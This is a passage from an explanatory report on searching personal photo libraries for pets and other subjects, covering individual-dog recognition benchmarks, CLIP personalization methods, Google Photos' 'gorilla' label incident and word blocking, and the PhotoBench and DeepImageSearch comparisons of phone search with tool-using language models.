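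| Encoder | Dogs of any breed | Dogs of the same breed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet categories | 97.2% | 85.0% |
| CLIP | 91.9% | 80.8% |
| MegaDescriptor, trained on individual animals of many species | 93.8% | 86.3% |
| Trained on PetFace | 99.0% | 98.3% |

Much of the success in the first column comes from recognising a dog's breed rather than the individual dog. The last row shows that the faces of two chihuahuas usually differ visibly, so the other encoders are weak because their representations miss differences that are present in the pixels. The test used one of the smaller 2021 versions of CLIP, and newer models may do better. The photos were also easier than those in a private library, because the researchers cropped and aligned every face and discarded about 30% of the original pictures, including those with several animals or badly aligned faces.

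Comparing two photos is also easier than picking one dog out of many. In *Beyond Humans*, De Marsico, Jain and Miglino (2026) took a network trained on ImageNet's categories and retrained it on dog faces. Each training triplet had two photos of one dog and one of another, and the network had to place the photos of the same dog closer together. On dogs it hadn't seen, it correctly judged whether two photos showed the same dog for 96.8% of pairs. When it had to find a dog in a gallery with one photo of each animal, the right dog came first 84.3% of the time and was in the top five 97.0% of the time. A second network, originally trained on human faces, judged 88.2% of pairs correctly but put the right dog first only 38.2% of the time.

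The gap arises because each additional dog is another chance for error. If each wrong dog has a 1% chance of outscoring the right one, and these chances are independent, the right dog has a 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, chance of beating 50 others. This matters for a database of lost pets, but the task is much easier in a family library with three dogs, unless two of them come from the same litter.

### Detect, crop, group and name

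Photo apps use such embeddings to group the photos in a library before anyone searches. Google's *Set up & manage your face groups* describes the same steps as Ente's face clustering, from detecting faces to letting the user name a group and search for it. Users can choose to include pets. Apple's *Find People and Pets in Photos on your iPhone or iPad* describes much the same process, which has covered dogs and cats since iOS 17.

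Apple has published a more detailed account of how its app groups people. One network finds faces and upper bodies, and two others compute embeddings, one for the face and one for the upper body. Clothing helps to identify someone whose face is turned away, but only for a day or so, so the software compares upper bodies only between photos from the same time and place. The software can't undo the joins it makes in its first round of grouping, so it joins only very close matches, which produces many small groups. A second round merges groups according to the median distance between their face embeddings. The phone usually does this overnight while it charges. When a new photo arrives, the software compares it with several representative pictures of each person instead of a single average, and it filters out faces too unclear to give a reliable embedding.

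That account doesn't cover pets, and the best combination of cues may differ for them. A dog's coat looks much the same every day, so its body should remain useful for recognition longer than a person's clothes. *Identifying Individual Dogs in Social Media Images* (2020) notes that human experts also find many dogs hard to tell apart and typically don't rely on faces alone. Its system uses whatever parts of the dog are visible.

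Once the owner has named a group "Biscuit", the app can look the name up like a tag, so the text encoder doesn't need to know that Biscuit is a dog. For "Biscuit on the beach", the app can rank the photos in that group by their similarity to "on the beach". In December 2025, Android Authority (2025) reported that Google had built its groups of people and pets more directly into search. As of October 2026, users still couldn't filter a single Google Photos album by pet. *Google Photos could soon make it easier to find people and pets* (Rao, 2026) reports signs of such a filter in the app's code.

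The method depends on the groups being right. CNN's *Google Photos can now identify your pets* (2017) describes a test of pet groups when Google introduced them. The app put five different West Highland terriers into one group, and several grey shih tzus and a grey rabbit into another. It grouped an orange tabby cat correctly. A Google spokeswoman said that owners of several similar dogs might have to remove wrongly grouped photos by hand. The test was small and is nine years old, but its mistakes match the PetFace results, in which general encoders did much worse within a breed than across breeds.

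### Teaching CLIP a new word

Naming a group labels some photos but doesn't teach the model anything. Researchers have also tried giving CLIP a word for the dog, which a user could then put into any sentence. *This is my unicorn, Fluffy* (Cohen, Gal and colleagues, 2022) introduced this approach. CLIP's text encoder first replaces each word, or part of a word, with a list of numbers, then combines these lists into one embedding for the sentence. The researchers added one new list, for the dog's word, to the vocabulary and left the encoder unchanged.

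Their method, PALAVRA, needs a few photos of the dog and the name of its general type, "dog". A small network, trained beforehand on ordinary captioned photos, makes a first guess at the new word from the photos' CLIP embeddings. The software then places the word in a sentence such as "A photo of a [new word]" and adjusts it to reduce the loss

L = −log { exp(cos(z, q)) / [exp(cos(z, q)) + 2 exp(cos(c, q))] }

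Here q is the embedding of the sentence, z is the average embedding of the owner's photos, and c is the embedding of the general type. The loss falls when q moves towards the photos and away from "dog". Without the push away from "dog", the new word could end up meaning little more than "dog". Contrasting with the general type also means the owner does not need to supply pictures of other dogs. This contrast resembles the query shift that Jeon and colleagues later used for "speckled", which worked much better when they subtracted the alternatives.

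Because each description in the test had one right photo, Cohen and colleagues measured the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right photo. If the right photo comes first in one search, second in another and tenth in a third, the MRR is (1 + 1/2 + 1/10) / 3, or 53%. The paper's best-known result is an MRR of 28.4%, compared with 18.8% for the best competing method, on a collection of clothes, not pets, with queries such as "White cabinets are behind the [new word]". A second collection contained objects and animals in videos.

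| Query | Clothes | Objects and animals in videos |
|---|---|---|
| Description with the general type, such as "skirt" | 17.6% | 37.6% |
| Average of that description and the example photos (strongest rival) | 18.8% | 47.2% |
| Description with the new word | 28.4% | 61.2% |
| New word without a description | 19.4% | 53.4% |

The new word and the rest of the sentence both contributed to the results. Two rival methods that changed the text encoder's output did worse when the query was a free description than when it was "a photo of" the item. For one of them, COLLIE, MRR on the videos fell from 35.6% to 6.2%. It had learned its correction from a single type of sentence, and the correction didn't carry over to others. PALAVRA avoids this by changing only what goes into the encoder.

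The video results are probably too optimistic for a photo library. The example pictures came from earlier in the same video as the test frames, so the animal had the same coat and collar, and often the same surroundings, in both. When a model had to outline the right object in a frame instead of ranking photos, the new words helped more with distinctive objects than with animals, which often appeared beside others of their kind.

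Like the query shift, a new word changes only the query, so a photo app could add one without reprocessing its library. But the word can only use differences that CLIP's image embeddings contain. Learned words could still exceed CLIP's 80.8% on dogs of the same breed, because that test compared whole embeddings, while a word could single out the part that records the notched ear.

### Comparing photos with photos

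Several newer methods skip the text encoder for this step and match the dog's reference photos directly with parts of other photos. *Personalization Toolkit* (Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest, PeKit, which requires no training. PeKit cuts the object out of each reference photo, averages DINOv2's features over the cut-out and stores the result. In a new photo, a detector proposes regions that might contain an object, and PeKit accepts a region if its cosine similarity to a stored example exceeds 0.75. It then draws a box around the object and passes the object's name to a multimodal language model, which can answer questions about it.

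Seifi and colleagues tested PeKit on pictures taken from people's videos, in which the objects were often far away, poorly lit or partly hidden. They compared it with MyVLM and Yo'LLaVA, two earlier systems that need training for every new object.

| | MyVLM | Yo'LLaVA | PeKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted pictures that show the object | 88.1% | 87.1% | 69.0% |
| Accepted pictures from other objects' videos | 85.4% | 15.6% | 0.1% |
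| Accepted pictures from the same video without the object | 95.3% | 38.1% | 4.0% |
| Accepted AI-made look-alikes | 45.8% | 38.6% | 40.7% |
| Precision | 8.0% | 42.1% | 90.1% |

The third row shows a shortcut similar to recognising a cow by the grass behind it. MyVLM accepted nearly every picture from the right video even if the object was out of view, which suggests that it had learned the scene. Separating the object from its background largely fixes this. In exchange for its high precision, PeKit misses almost a third of the true matches, and when it had to find two particular things in the same picture, it succeeded only 45.4% of the time. It also has trouble with small objects, because DINOv2 divides a picture into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and a distant dog may cover only a few of them.

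Cutting out the object doesn't help against look-alikes. For the fourth row, the researchers had an image generator imitate each object while changing its specific characteristics, and all three systems accepted roughly 40% or more of the imitations. These pictures also differ from ordinary photos in style, so the rate may not apply to two dogs of the same breed.

*IIR-VLM* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) focuses on look-alikes. Its test shows a model one photo of a pet and five similar candidates, one of which is the same animal, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. The researchers took a small multimodal language model, added an encoder trained to distinguish individual pets, and trained the combination on puzzles of this kind.

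| Model | Right pet chosen |
|---|---|
| Small model without further training (Qwen2.5-VL-3B) | 49.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.6% |
| Small model trained on the puzzles | 86.7% |
| The same, with the specialised encoder | 88.3% |
| The same, also trained to write captions | 92.2% |

At least for pets, most of the improvement came from training on look-alikes, and only 1.6 points came from the specialised encoder. The encoder mattered more when the researchers made the candidates more similar. It also made a large difference without a language model. In tests that matched household products by comparing DINOv2's embeddings, retraining DINOv2 to recognise individual products raised accuracy from 58.5% to 91.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro is no longer Google's best model, so general models may have caught up. Each puzzle also includes a correct candidate, whereas a search for Biscuit has to reject every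 dog in a photo without Biscuit.

In *FoundYou*, Trivigno and colleagues (2026) use one model both to outline an object and to search for it. They start from SAM 2, a network that follows an object through a video by keeping a memory of it and comparing each new frame with that memory. Following one of two similar mugs requires SAM 2 to tell them apart. But consecutive frames are nearly identical, and the researchers found that SAM 2's features for an object change when its position or background does. They therefore added small layers and trained them on pairs of unrelated photos, including many pictures of different but similar objects.

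In a collection of 432 images, FoundYou reached a mean average precision of 92.1%, compared with 65.3% for the only earlier system that did both jobs. ILIAS is a much harder test, with photos of 1,232 objects mixed in among 100 million others. SigLIP picked the 1,000 most promising images for each query and FoundYou reordered them, which raised the score from 19.6% to 32.5%. In a separate comparison on ILIAS, using four reference photos instead of one raised the score from 30.1% to 34.2%. Perfect reordering would have given only 38.9%, because SigLIP had already missed many of the right photos.

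That first stage is hard to avoid. FoundYou processes about 90 images per second on a powerful graphics card, so each query over 20,000 photos would take nearly four minutes. For "my dog", however, an app could use a detector to find all the dogs in advance and compare only those. The tests used objects such as handbags and mugs, which keep their shape, whereas a dog's shape changes as it moves and grows.

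### Puppies, haircuts and odd angles

All these methods could fail when a dog's appearance changes, but there is much less evidence on this than on look-alikes. Kharevych (2017), in *Meow it's even easier to find your furry friends in Google Photos*, promoted Google's pet groups as a way to find old photos of "Oliver as a puppy", but this is an advertised use, not a measurement. PetFace can't answer the question because it has no age labels, and the photos on a shop's or shelter's page probably cover only a short part of an animal's life.

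The way an app groups photos may matter as much as the encoder. Suppose an owner photographs a puppy every month as it grows up, and each month's pictures closely resemble the next month's, although the puppy and the adult look quite different. Software that joins each photo to its nearest neighbour could group the whole series together, but it could also join two terriers through one blurred photo that resembles both. Apple's rule for people, which uses the median distance between two groups, guards against such accidental links but may leave the puppy and the adult in separate groups, which the owner can then merge by hand.

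Grooming can also make a dog harder to recognise. A close trim changes a poodle's outline and texture, which help identify it when its face is hidden. Markings on the skin or around the eyes may remain after the trim, so the effect probably depends on the breed.

De Marsico and colleagues also tested their method on primates, which gives some indirect evidence about odd angles because the photos were often blurred and showed the face from various sides. With the threshold set to accept 1% of wrong matches, their best models accepted about 82% of true matches for lemurs, 71% for golden monkeys and 63% for chimpanzees. The species differ as well as the photos, so the errors can't be attributed to poor angles alone. Apple reports that its method recognises people in extreme poses and with hidden faces, partly because it also uses the upper body, but gives no comparable figure for dogs.

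### How look-alikes affect a search

In a hypothetical library with 300 photos of the owner's dog and 200 of other dogs, an app that accepts 95% of the true matches returns 285 correct photos. If it also accepts 5% of the photos of other dogs, it returns 10 wrong photos, and precision is 285/295, or about 97%. If it accepts 40% of them because the dogs look alike, it returns 80 wrong photos, and precision drops to 285/365, or about 78%, while recall stays at 95%.

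The PetFace results allow a rough check of these rates. Assume that the scores of matching pairs and of mismatched pairs form two bell curves of equal width. The share of other dogs that an app accepts, when it accepts 95% of true matches, is then

f = Φ(1.645 − √2 Φ⁻¹(AUC))

where Φ(u) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below u, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation. The table applies this formula to the AUC values for dogs and then works out the precision in the invented library.

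| Encoder and other dogs | Other dogs accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on PetFace, any breed | 5% | 97% |
| Trained on PetFace, same breed | 9% | 94% |
| CLIP, any breed | 37% | 79% |
| CLIP, same breed | 66% | 68% |

By this estimate, CLIP's embeddings would give a rate of about 40% with dogs of all breeds and do worse with dogs of the same breed. An encoder trained on individual pets would keep most of its precision even within a breed. Real scores may not follow bell curves, and photos in a private library are messier than PetFace's cropped faces. But an app can compare a new photo with dozens of pictures of the dog, while PetFace's test allowed only one.

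Precision also depends on how common the dog is in the library. Suppose the user is looking for a neighbour's dog that appears in 30 of the 500 dog photos. If the app accepts the same 95% of true matches and 5% of the other dog photos, it returns 28 or 29 right photos and 23 or 24 wrong ones, a precision of 55%. If it accepts 40% of the others, precision falls to 13%.

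## Photo apps in use

In a photo app, the image model works alongside other software, such as a face detector, a store of dates and places, and rules about which results to show. The photos come from private libraries rather than research collections, so laboratory results may not carry over. Companies publish few figures on how well their apps work, and most evidence comes from developers' accounts, journalists' tests and, since 2026, measurements on real albums.

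### Google's first search over untagged photos

In May 2013 Google began letting people search their own photos without labelling them first. Rosenberg, who worked on the system, explains that it used a convolutional network similar to the winner of the ImageNet competition the previous October. On Google's test set, the network had twice the average precision of the other methods the company had tried. Google launched it a little over six months later.

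The developers began with about 2,000 categories, drawn from the most popular labels on Google+ Photos, the photo service of Google's former social network. They chose only labels for things that a person could recognise by sight, and trained the network on about 5,000 images for each. At launch they used only the 1,100 categories with the highest precision. This spared users many wrong results, but the network supplied no tags for the other 900 or so categories. Each category had a code instead of a word, so the animal and the car maker called "jaguar" remained separate.

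The training images came from the web, where a picture of a flower is often a close-up of a single bloom. In a private photo, the flower may appear with a fence and half a garden. Rosenberg reports that the network handled this difference well. It even recognised "dance", "kiss" and "meal", which have no typical colour, texture or shape. The meals in the published examples are a table of shared dishes, an omelette with salad and a whole fish in sauce. None of the examples shows food that isn't a meal, such as cakes in a shop window, so they don't show whether the network could distinguish meals from other food.

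The developers were surprised that "car" worked for both the outside and the inside of a car. The network's final layer has only one list of weights per category, but one list is enough if the earlier layers provide a suitable feature for each view. Suppose one feature responds to wheels and bodywork and another to dashboards. An exterior view is then [1, 0], an interior view [0, 1] and a kitchen [0, 0]. The weights [1, 1] give both car photos a score of 1 and the kitchen a score of 0.

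The network also mistook a donkey and a goat for dogs, and a banana slug and a millipede for snakes. Rosenberg considers these errors reasonable because a person might make them too, unlike other systems' mistakes, such as taking a tree for a dog. The account includes no error rate for private photos, and the developers picked the examples. Visual similarity is also a poor guide to how much harm a mistake does, as an error in Google's next photo app showed.

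### The "gorilla" label

Google released Google Photos as a separate app in May 2015. On 28 June the software developer Jacky Alciné was looking through the categories the app had created. WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015) recounts that the app had correctly identified a brother's graduation, but had labelled pictures of Alciné and a friend, who are both Black, "gorillas", a comparison with a long racist history. The Google executive Yonatan Zunger replied to Alciné, "This is 100% not OK", according to the BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder*.

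According to a 2015 news report in the AI Incident Database, Google's first fix didn't work, so the company stopped applying the label "gorilla" to any photo. Zunger also promised longer-term improvements, including better recognition of dark-skinned faces.

WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) tested Google Photos on a collection of 40,000 images containing many animals. The app found pandas, poodles, baboons and orangutans, but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". Google confirmed that it was blocking those four words.

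*Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (The New York Times, 2023) compared four companies' apps using 44 images. Google Photos now found no baboons or orangutans either, so the block had apparently grown. It did find lemurs, which look much less like people. Apple Photos behaved similarly and returned results for "gorilla" only when the word appeared in the picture, for example on a roll of Gorilla Tape. Microsoft's OneDrive found none of the animals. Amazon Photos returned various primates for "gorilla" and was also too inclusive in searches for other animals.

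When shown a gorilla, Google Lens, which searches the web with a photo, did not name the animal but displayed pictures of other gorillas as visual matches. Google's software could therefore group gorillas by appearance. Users couldn't find them by name because of a company decision, not because of how the software was trained.

WIRED also found searches that failed because of how the software interpreted the words. In a set of more than 10,000 images from face-recognition research, "black man" and "black woman" returned black-and-white pictures of men and women. "African american" returned a picture of grazing antelope.

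The cause of the original error is less certain than Google's response. Two former employees who had worked on the technology told The New York Times that the training collection contained too few photos of Black people and that Google had asked too few employees to test the feature before launch. Their account is plausible and fits Zunger's promise, but the newspaper cites no counts of the training photos and no experiment in which adding more photos of Black people removed the error. Poor lighting or a low threshold for showing labels may also have contributed, but that is conjecture.

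Apple declined to comment, so the claim that it blocked the words deliberately is also conjecture. Vicente Ordóñez, a computer-vision researcher, guessed that by 2023 both companies could tell primates from people but didn't want to risk another mistake.

A hypothetical example shows why the risk of labelling people as gorillas is hard to remove. Suppose 30,000 of every 100,000 photos show people and one shows a gorilla. If the software finds every gorilla but mislabels one in 10,000 photos of people, it still produces three offensive labels for every correct one. A Google spokesman told The New York Times that the benefit of labelling monkeys and apes "does not outweigh the risk of harm".

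The 2023 test appears to be the latest of its kind, so it is unclear whether the block still applies at the end of 2026. Google still blocks other words. In August, Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) reported that searches for "cannabis" and "marijuana" returned nothing, even where the drug is legal. An empty result can therefore be due to company policy rather than a failure to recognise what is in the photos.

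### PhotoBench: measurements on three real albums

Press tests can reveal a blocked word, but measuring recall requires a complete list of the right photos for each search. *PhotoBench* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the phone maker OPPO, provides such lists for three private albums. The researchers bought whole albums and removed or masked only sensitive material, so the blurred shots and near-duplicates stayed in. The albums contain 3,582 photos from 2018 to 2025, and 83.4% still have their time and place data.

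A language model wrote the test's 1,188 queries, not the photos' owners. After software grouped the photos into events, the model guessed why the owner had taken a particular photo and wrote short searches for it. Three search methods then collected up to 50 candidates each, and people decided which were right. If all three methods missed a suitable photo, the test would wrongly count it as an error if a system returned it.

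People sorted the queries by the information needed to answer them. "Cat under the car" can be answered from the picture alone, "passing Tianjin West Station" requires knowing where the photo was taken, and "Dabao's photo" requires knowing who Dabao is, because the name is a private nickname. The table gives the average Recall@10 for three kinds of search.

| Information needed | Image embeddings | Written captions | Language models with tools |
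|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | 72.3% | 75.0% | 71.1% |
| Time or place | 7.2% | 7.9% | 57.9% |
| Identity | 11.7% | 8.4% | 75.1% |
| Picture and time or place | 63.4% | 65.5% | 63.4% |
| Picture and identity | 52.6% | 51.0% | 40.1% |
| Identity and time or place | 12.0% | 11.2% | 60.2% |
| All three | 51.4% | 46.5% | 37.5% |

The first column covers ten models: one version of CLIP, two of SigLIP 2 and seven larger encoders built from multimodal language models. The queries were in Chinese, which the CLIP model handled very badly. With English queries, purely visual searches averaged 77.3%, and the scores for identity and for time or place stayed about as low.

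These low scores are unsurprising, since an embedding computed from pixels doesn't contain a date or the name of the owner's sister. The caption results are more informative because the researchers added details such as time and place to GPT-4o's description of each photo. A text encoder then compared the combined text with the query. Recall@10 on time and place was still only 7.9%, probably because text embeddings measure rough similarity of meaning. "May 2023" and "May 2024" are nearly the same phrase, but a search for one should exclude the other.

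### How a cake can stand in for "birthday"

Image embeddings did surprisingly well on queries that required all three kinds of information, although they had access to only one. Xu and colleagues attribute this to what they call the visual-anchor effect, in which something visible stands in for the missing facts, as a cake does for a birthday.

Suppose a user searches for "Mum's birthday dinner last May". The encoder can't identify Mum or the date, but it gives photos of a cake with candles a high score for "birthday". If the library has 12 cake photos and 10 come from that dinner, returning all of them gives a precision of 83%. Precision falls as the library includes more birthdays. With five birthdays and ten cake photos from each, it is only 20%.

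The test's design may have strengthened the effect. Xu and colleagues' instructions for summarising events gave "cake→birthday" as an example of a sensible inference. Some queries about birthdays may therefore exist only because a language model inferred one from a cake, and a birthday without a cake would be less likely to produce such a query. The researchers' explanation fits the results, but they haven't tested it directly, for example by editing the cakes out of the photos to see whether the scores fell.

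### Phones compared with tool-using language models

The language models in the test could plan a search in several steps, using a visual search based on embeddings, a filter for times and places, a face search, and a tool for combining lists of photos. This lets a model treat dates and people as exact conditions. To find "Photos of New Year's Eve dinner with my parents", it can look up the parents' face groups, keep only photos from the right date, search for dinners, and return the photos that appear in all the lists.

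The researchers compared nine such models with the built-in photo search of six flagship phones, which they identify only as A to F. Because these systems decide for themselves how many photos to return, the main measure was F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A search with 50% precision and 100% recall has an F1 of 67%. The table shows averages over many searches, so its F1 values can't be calculated exactly from the precision and recall columns. The last two columns cover searches for photos that don't exist, where the correct response is to return nothing.

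| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | Impossible searches that returned nothing | Empty results that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone A | 22.8% | 47.3% | 25.6% | 73.2% | 18.2% |
| Phone B | 16.0% | 17.2% | 14.4% | 80.5% | 12.4% |
| Phone C | 33.7% | 50.1% | 34.4% | 48.8% | 20.1% |
| Phone D | 34.9% | 47.7% | 34.5% | 79.7% | 25.5% |
| Phone E | 40.9% | 43.3% | 38.3% | 82.3% | 20.9% |
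| Phone F | 37.6% | 65.4% | 40.2% | 63.4% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 50.8% | 71.6% | 51.9% | 6.7% | 14.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.9% | 74.7% | 50.5% | 13.3% | 18.2% |
| OpenAI o3 | 44.6% | 75.2% | 48.0% | 33.3% | 34.5% |

On searches for identity alone, Qwen3-235B, the best of the language models, had an F1 of 93.4%, compared with 0 to 10.3% for the phones. But the phones probably lacked the information they needed. According to the appendix, the researchers reset each phone, copied the photos over by USB, waited 24 hours for indexing and ran the queries. The appendix includes no step in which anyone entered names or family relationships. The language models could use face groups that people had already labelled with roles such as "spouse" or "colleague".

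The phones' scores on these searches are therefore a poor measure of how well they recognise faces. The missing names also lower the phones' overall F1, since many of the queries involve people.

On searches that didn't need names, the gap was much smaller or reversed. Phone E had an F1 of 40.6% on purely visual searches, and Qwen3-235B had 37.6%. On searches about times and places, Phone F scored 76.7% and Qwen3-235B 72.3%. The language model was ahead on searches that combined the picture with a time or place, with 45.7% against 40.4% for the best phone.

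The visual scores look low next to a Recall@10 of about 72%, but they are F1 scores, which also drop when a system returns wrong photos. Choosing how many photos to return seems to be hard for both phones and language models.

More tools didn't always help. In a separate test, Qwen3-235B's F1 on identity searches rose from 8.7% with visual search alone to 90.1% with all the tools, but on searches that needed all three kinds of information, it fell from 35.1% to 32.5%. One reason is that errors accumulate. If three filters each keep 80% of the right photos, and their mistakes are independent, only 51% (0.8³) pass all three. A photo that shows Mum from behind may fail the face search even though it matches the cake and the date. Xu and colleagues also blame poor planning by the language models, such as combining conditions too strictly.

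### Searches for photos that do not exist

People sometimes search for a photo they never took. One query in the study was "Sunset photos at the beach last summer", but the album contained no beach photos from that summer. An embedding search returned sunsets from other places and beaches from other years. A language model using tools filtered the album by place and date and correctly reported that there were no such photos.

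That success was unusual. The nine language models returned an empty result for only 6.7 to 35% of the impossible searches, while the phones did so for 48.8 to 82.3%. Xu and colleagues conclude that the language models tend to return photos even when none match, whereas phone makers prefer no result to a wrong one.

The phones' advantage is partly misleading, because a phone that never returned anything would score 100%. Phone B returned nothing for 80.5% of the impossible searches, but only 12.4% of its empty results were correct. The rest were for searches that did have matching photos.

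Missing names may also have improved the phones' results on the impossible searches. The researchers created some of these searches by changing a family role or putting a person at an event they didn't attend. Without names, a phone may correctly return nothing only because it can't identify the person.

Tool-using models can be better than this at rejecting impossible searches. Xu and colleagues describe their own system, which runs on much smaller models. It tries simple rules first and uses a language model to plan only the difficult searches. It reached an F1 of 63.3% on ordinary searches and rejected 53.3% of the impossible ones, and 50.8% of its empty results were correct. The same team designed both the system and the test, so testing it on other albums would be fairer.

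The test uses only three albums, so one owner's habits can strongly affect the results. Many of the photos come from Chinese cities, and the language models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. Xu and colleagues also point out that phone makers often optimise for particular subjects, such as pets and identity documents, which the test doesn't examine separately. It therefore gives no success rate for "sunset" or "my dog" on any phone.

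### When the clue is in another photo

In most of these searches, the software can judge each photo separately, using the image, the date and the names. Sometimes the necessary clue is in a different photo. *DeepImageSearch* (Deng, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user looking for concert pictures in which only the lead singer is on stage. The user remembers a blue-and-white logo at the venue, but the logo isn't in those pictures. The software has to find the logo in another photo, identify the concert, and then look for the singer in the other photos of that concert.

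Cosine similarity alone can't distinguish photos of two concerts if the singers look the same in both. The photos will have nearly the same embeddings, so they will get nearly the same score for any query. A better text encoder wouldn't help, because the information that separates the concerts isn't in either photo. An app could work around this by storing a description of the event with each photo, or by searching in several steps.

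The test has 122 queries over 109,467 public Flickr photos from 57 users, whose collections cover 3.4 years on average. Slightly less than half of the queries concern photos from one event, as in the concert example. The others connect several events, such as a search for a statue that appears in photos from different trips within half a year.

Language models had tools to search images, read photos' dates and places, filter photos by them, look at photos and search the web. They could also save lists of photos for later steps. The table shows how often some of the models returned exactly the right set of photos, and their F1 scores for the two types of query.

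| Model | Exactly the right set | F1, one event | F1, several events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.7% | 60.0% | 50.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24.6% | 55.2% | 41.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13.1% | 32.9% | 27.4% |
| GPT-4o | 5.7% | 17.1% | 25.9% |

All these results used the same 8-billion-parameter image encoder. Replacing it with a 2-billion-parameter one raised Claude Opus 4.5's share of exact answers to 32.0%, while some other models improved and others got worse. Embedding quality therefore doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. Breakdowns in reasoning accounted for 36 to 50% of the failures the researchers examined in four models. In these cases, the model reached the right part of the collection but then stopped too early or forgot a condition. The next most common error was confusing similar people or objects.

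Chance also had a large effect on the results. Gemini 3 Flash's F1 score rose from 35.4% to 60.8% when it ran several times on each query and only the best answer counted. A photo app couldn't use this method, because choosing the best answer requires knowing which photos are right. Taking a majority vote among the runs helped much less.

Ordinary embedding searches reached a Recall@10 of only 24 to 30%, but the test was designed to be difficult for them. Deng and colleagues kept 122 of 2,000 proposed queries and rejected any that direct matching could solve. The results show how hard such searches are but not how often users make them. The test covers somewhat newer models than PhotoBench, though stronger ones have since appeared.

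### Ask Photos and the return of classic search

Google has added a language model to photo search on a large scale. In *Ask Photos*, Selier (2024) announced a search based on Gemini, Google's family of language models, that would find particular memories and answer questions about a user's photo library. Later that year, Google let users type fuller descriptions, such as "Alice and me laughing", into the ordinary search. The company said nearly half a billion people searched Google Photos every month.

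In autumn 2024 Google was still testing the new search with a small group of users, and Android Authority later described "a very bumpy year" for the feature. A reviewer who had disliked the first version praised an updated one in Android Authority's *I hated Google Photos' AI search feature, but after the latest update* (2025).

Other users continued to complain, and in March 2026 Google announced a simple switch back to the older search (Ars Technica, *After complaints, Google will make it easier to disable gen AI search*, 2026). By July, people who had opted in could change the type of search directly from the results page (Mangalam, *Google Photos adds a quick toggle between AI and classic search*, 2026). Anyone who hasn't opted in gets the classic search, according to Google's help page, *Use Ask Photos for photos, information & assistance*.

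Android Authority's *If Google Photos search feels worse lately, try this simple fix* (2026) describes users who found it harder to locate specific pictures with Gemini and got faster, more reliable results after turning it off. These are personal reports from Reddit and X, without precision or recall figures, and satisfied users have less reason to post, so the complaints don't establish which search is more accurate. But they do suggest that many people prefer a quick list of matches to a conversation, and someone who only wants "sunset" gains little from a language model that plans a search.

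A language model is more useful for "my dog". Google's *Gemini features in Photos privacy hub* says that Ask Photos can use named face groups and facts that users have asked it to remember. In *Google Photos could finally learn to do your photo chores*, Siddiqui (2026) describes how a reporter activated an unreleased version of Ask Photos in November 2026 and asked it to find two pictures of "my dog", enhance them and put them in a new album. The software determined that the dog was Lucy, searched for "Photos of Lucy", reviewed 200 results, edited two of them and asked for approval before saving anything.

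The language model thus replaces "my dog" with a name that the app can look up among its groups of pets. Siddiqui doesn't say where the software found the name, or how many of the 200 results showed Lucy. If the app had grouped Lucy with a similar dog, the language model would have started from the wrong photos, though it might have detected the mistake while reviewing them.

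## Tests on unusual photographs, and what wrong results show

Personal photo libraries contain many pictures that people seldom put on the web, such as a chair lying on its side, a toothbrush on a kitchen shelf or a dog just back from the groomer. Researchers call a picture out of distribution if it is unlike a model's training data. It is hard to know in advance which pictures are out of distribution for CLIP-type models, because their training data cover so much of the web and are often not public. Researchers therefore collect unusual pictures and check which ones the models get wrong.

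### Odd angles and unfamiliar homes

For *ObjectNet* (2019), Barbu, Mayo and colleagues had workers photograph objects in their own homes. The workers followed randomly varied instructions on how to turn each object, where to put it and which angle to photograph it from, so a chair might lie on its back in a bathroom. The collection has 50,000 pictures in 313 categories, 113 of which also occur in ImageNet. On these shared categories, the performance of networks trained on ImageNet dropped by 40 to 45%.

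The strange angles were only one cause of the errors. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) pointed out that the networks had received whole scenes, which may contain several objects. According to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), showing the networks only the object improved performance by 20 to 30%.

Newer models do far better. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports that a CLIP-type model from Meta scored 88.2% on the 113 shared categories, and a large SigLIP 2 scored 88.0%. The researchers argue that this usual form of the test favours models that are good at ImageNet's categories. On all 313 categories, the two models scored 79.0% and 78.1%, though some of that drop may reflect the larger number of possible answers. A small SigLIP 2, closer to what a phone can run, fell from 73.6% to 59.1%.

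Models can also misidentify ordinary objects because those objects look different in different places. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) tested six recognition systems on Dollar Street, a collection of household photos from 264 homes in 54 countries. People judged whether any of a system's five best guesses was right. Accuracy was about 10% lower for homes with a monthly income below $50 than for homes above $3,500, and about 15 percentage points lower in Somalia and Burkina Faso than in the United States. In one example, all the systems mistook soap in a Nepalese home for food.

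The researchers named two likely causes in the training data. Popular image collections contained few pictures from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia, and their makers had mostly used English words to search for pictures. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023) later examined how the objects themselves differ between poorer and richer homes. Nappies differed most in colour, shape and texture, and kitchen sinks in shape, pose and background.

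The gap between income groups remains. *STAMP* (2026) found that better models improved results for all income groups, but by more percentage points for richer households. Its 1,600 photos came from homes with monthly incomes of $210 to $1,841, so they leave out the poorest homes in the 2019 study. Tschannen and colleagues report that SigLIP 2 slightly reduced the gap.

Some of the errors are disagreements about words. DeVries and colleagues noticed that "refrigerators" in poorer homes could mean pots and pans that people use to keep things cool. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) cites a straw mat that Dollar Street labels "bed", and adds the object's ordinary name and function to the label. A model that answers "straw mat" has recognised the object but fails the original test. Such labels may help explain why one version of SigLIP 2 scored 55.2% on Dollar Street but 94.9% on GeoDE, another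 geographically varied collection of objects.

### OODConceptBench: 560 unusual concepts

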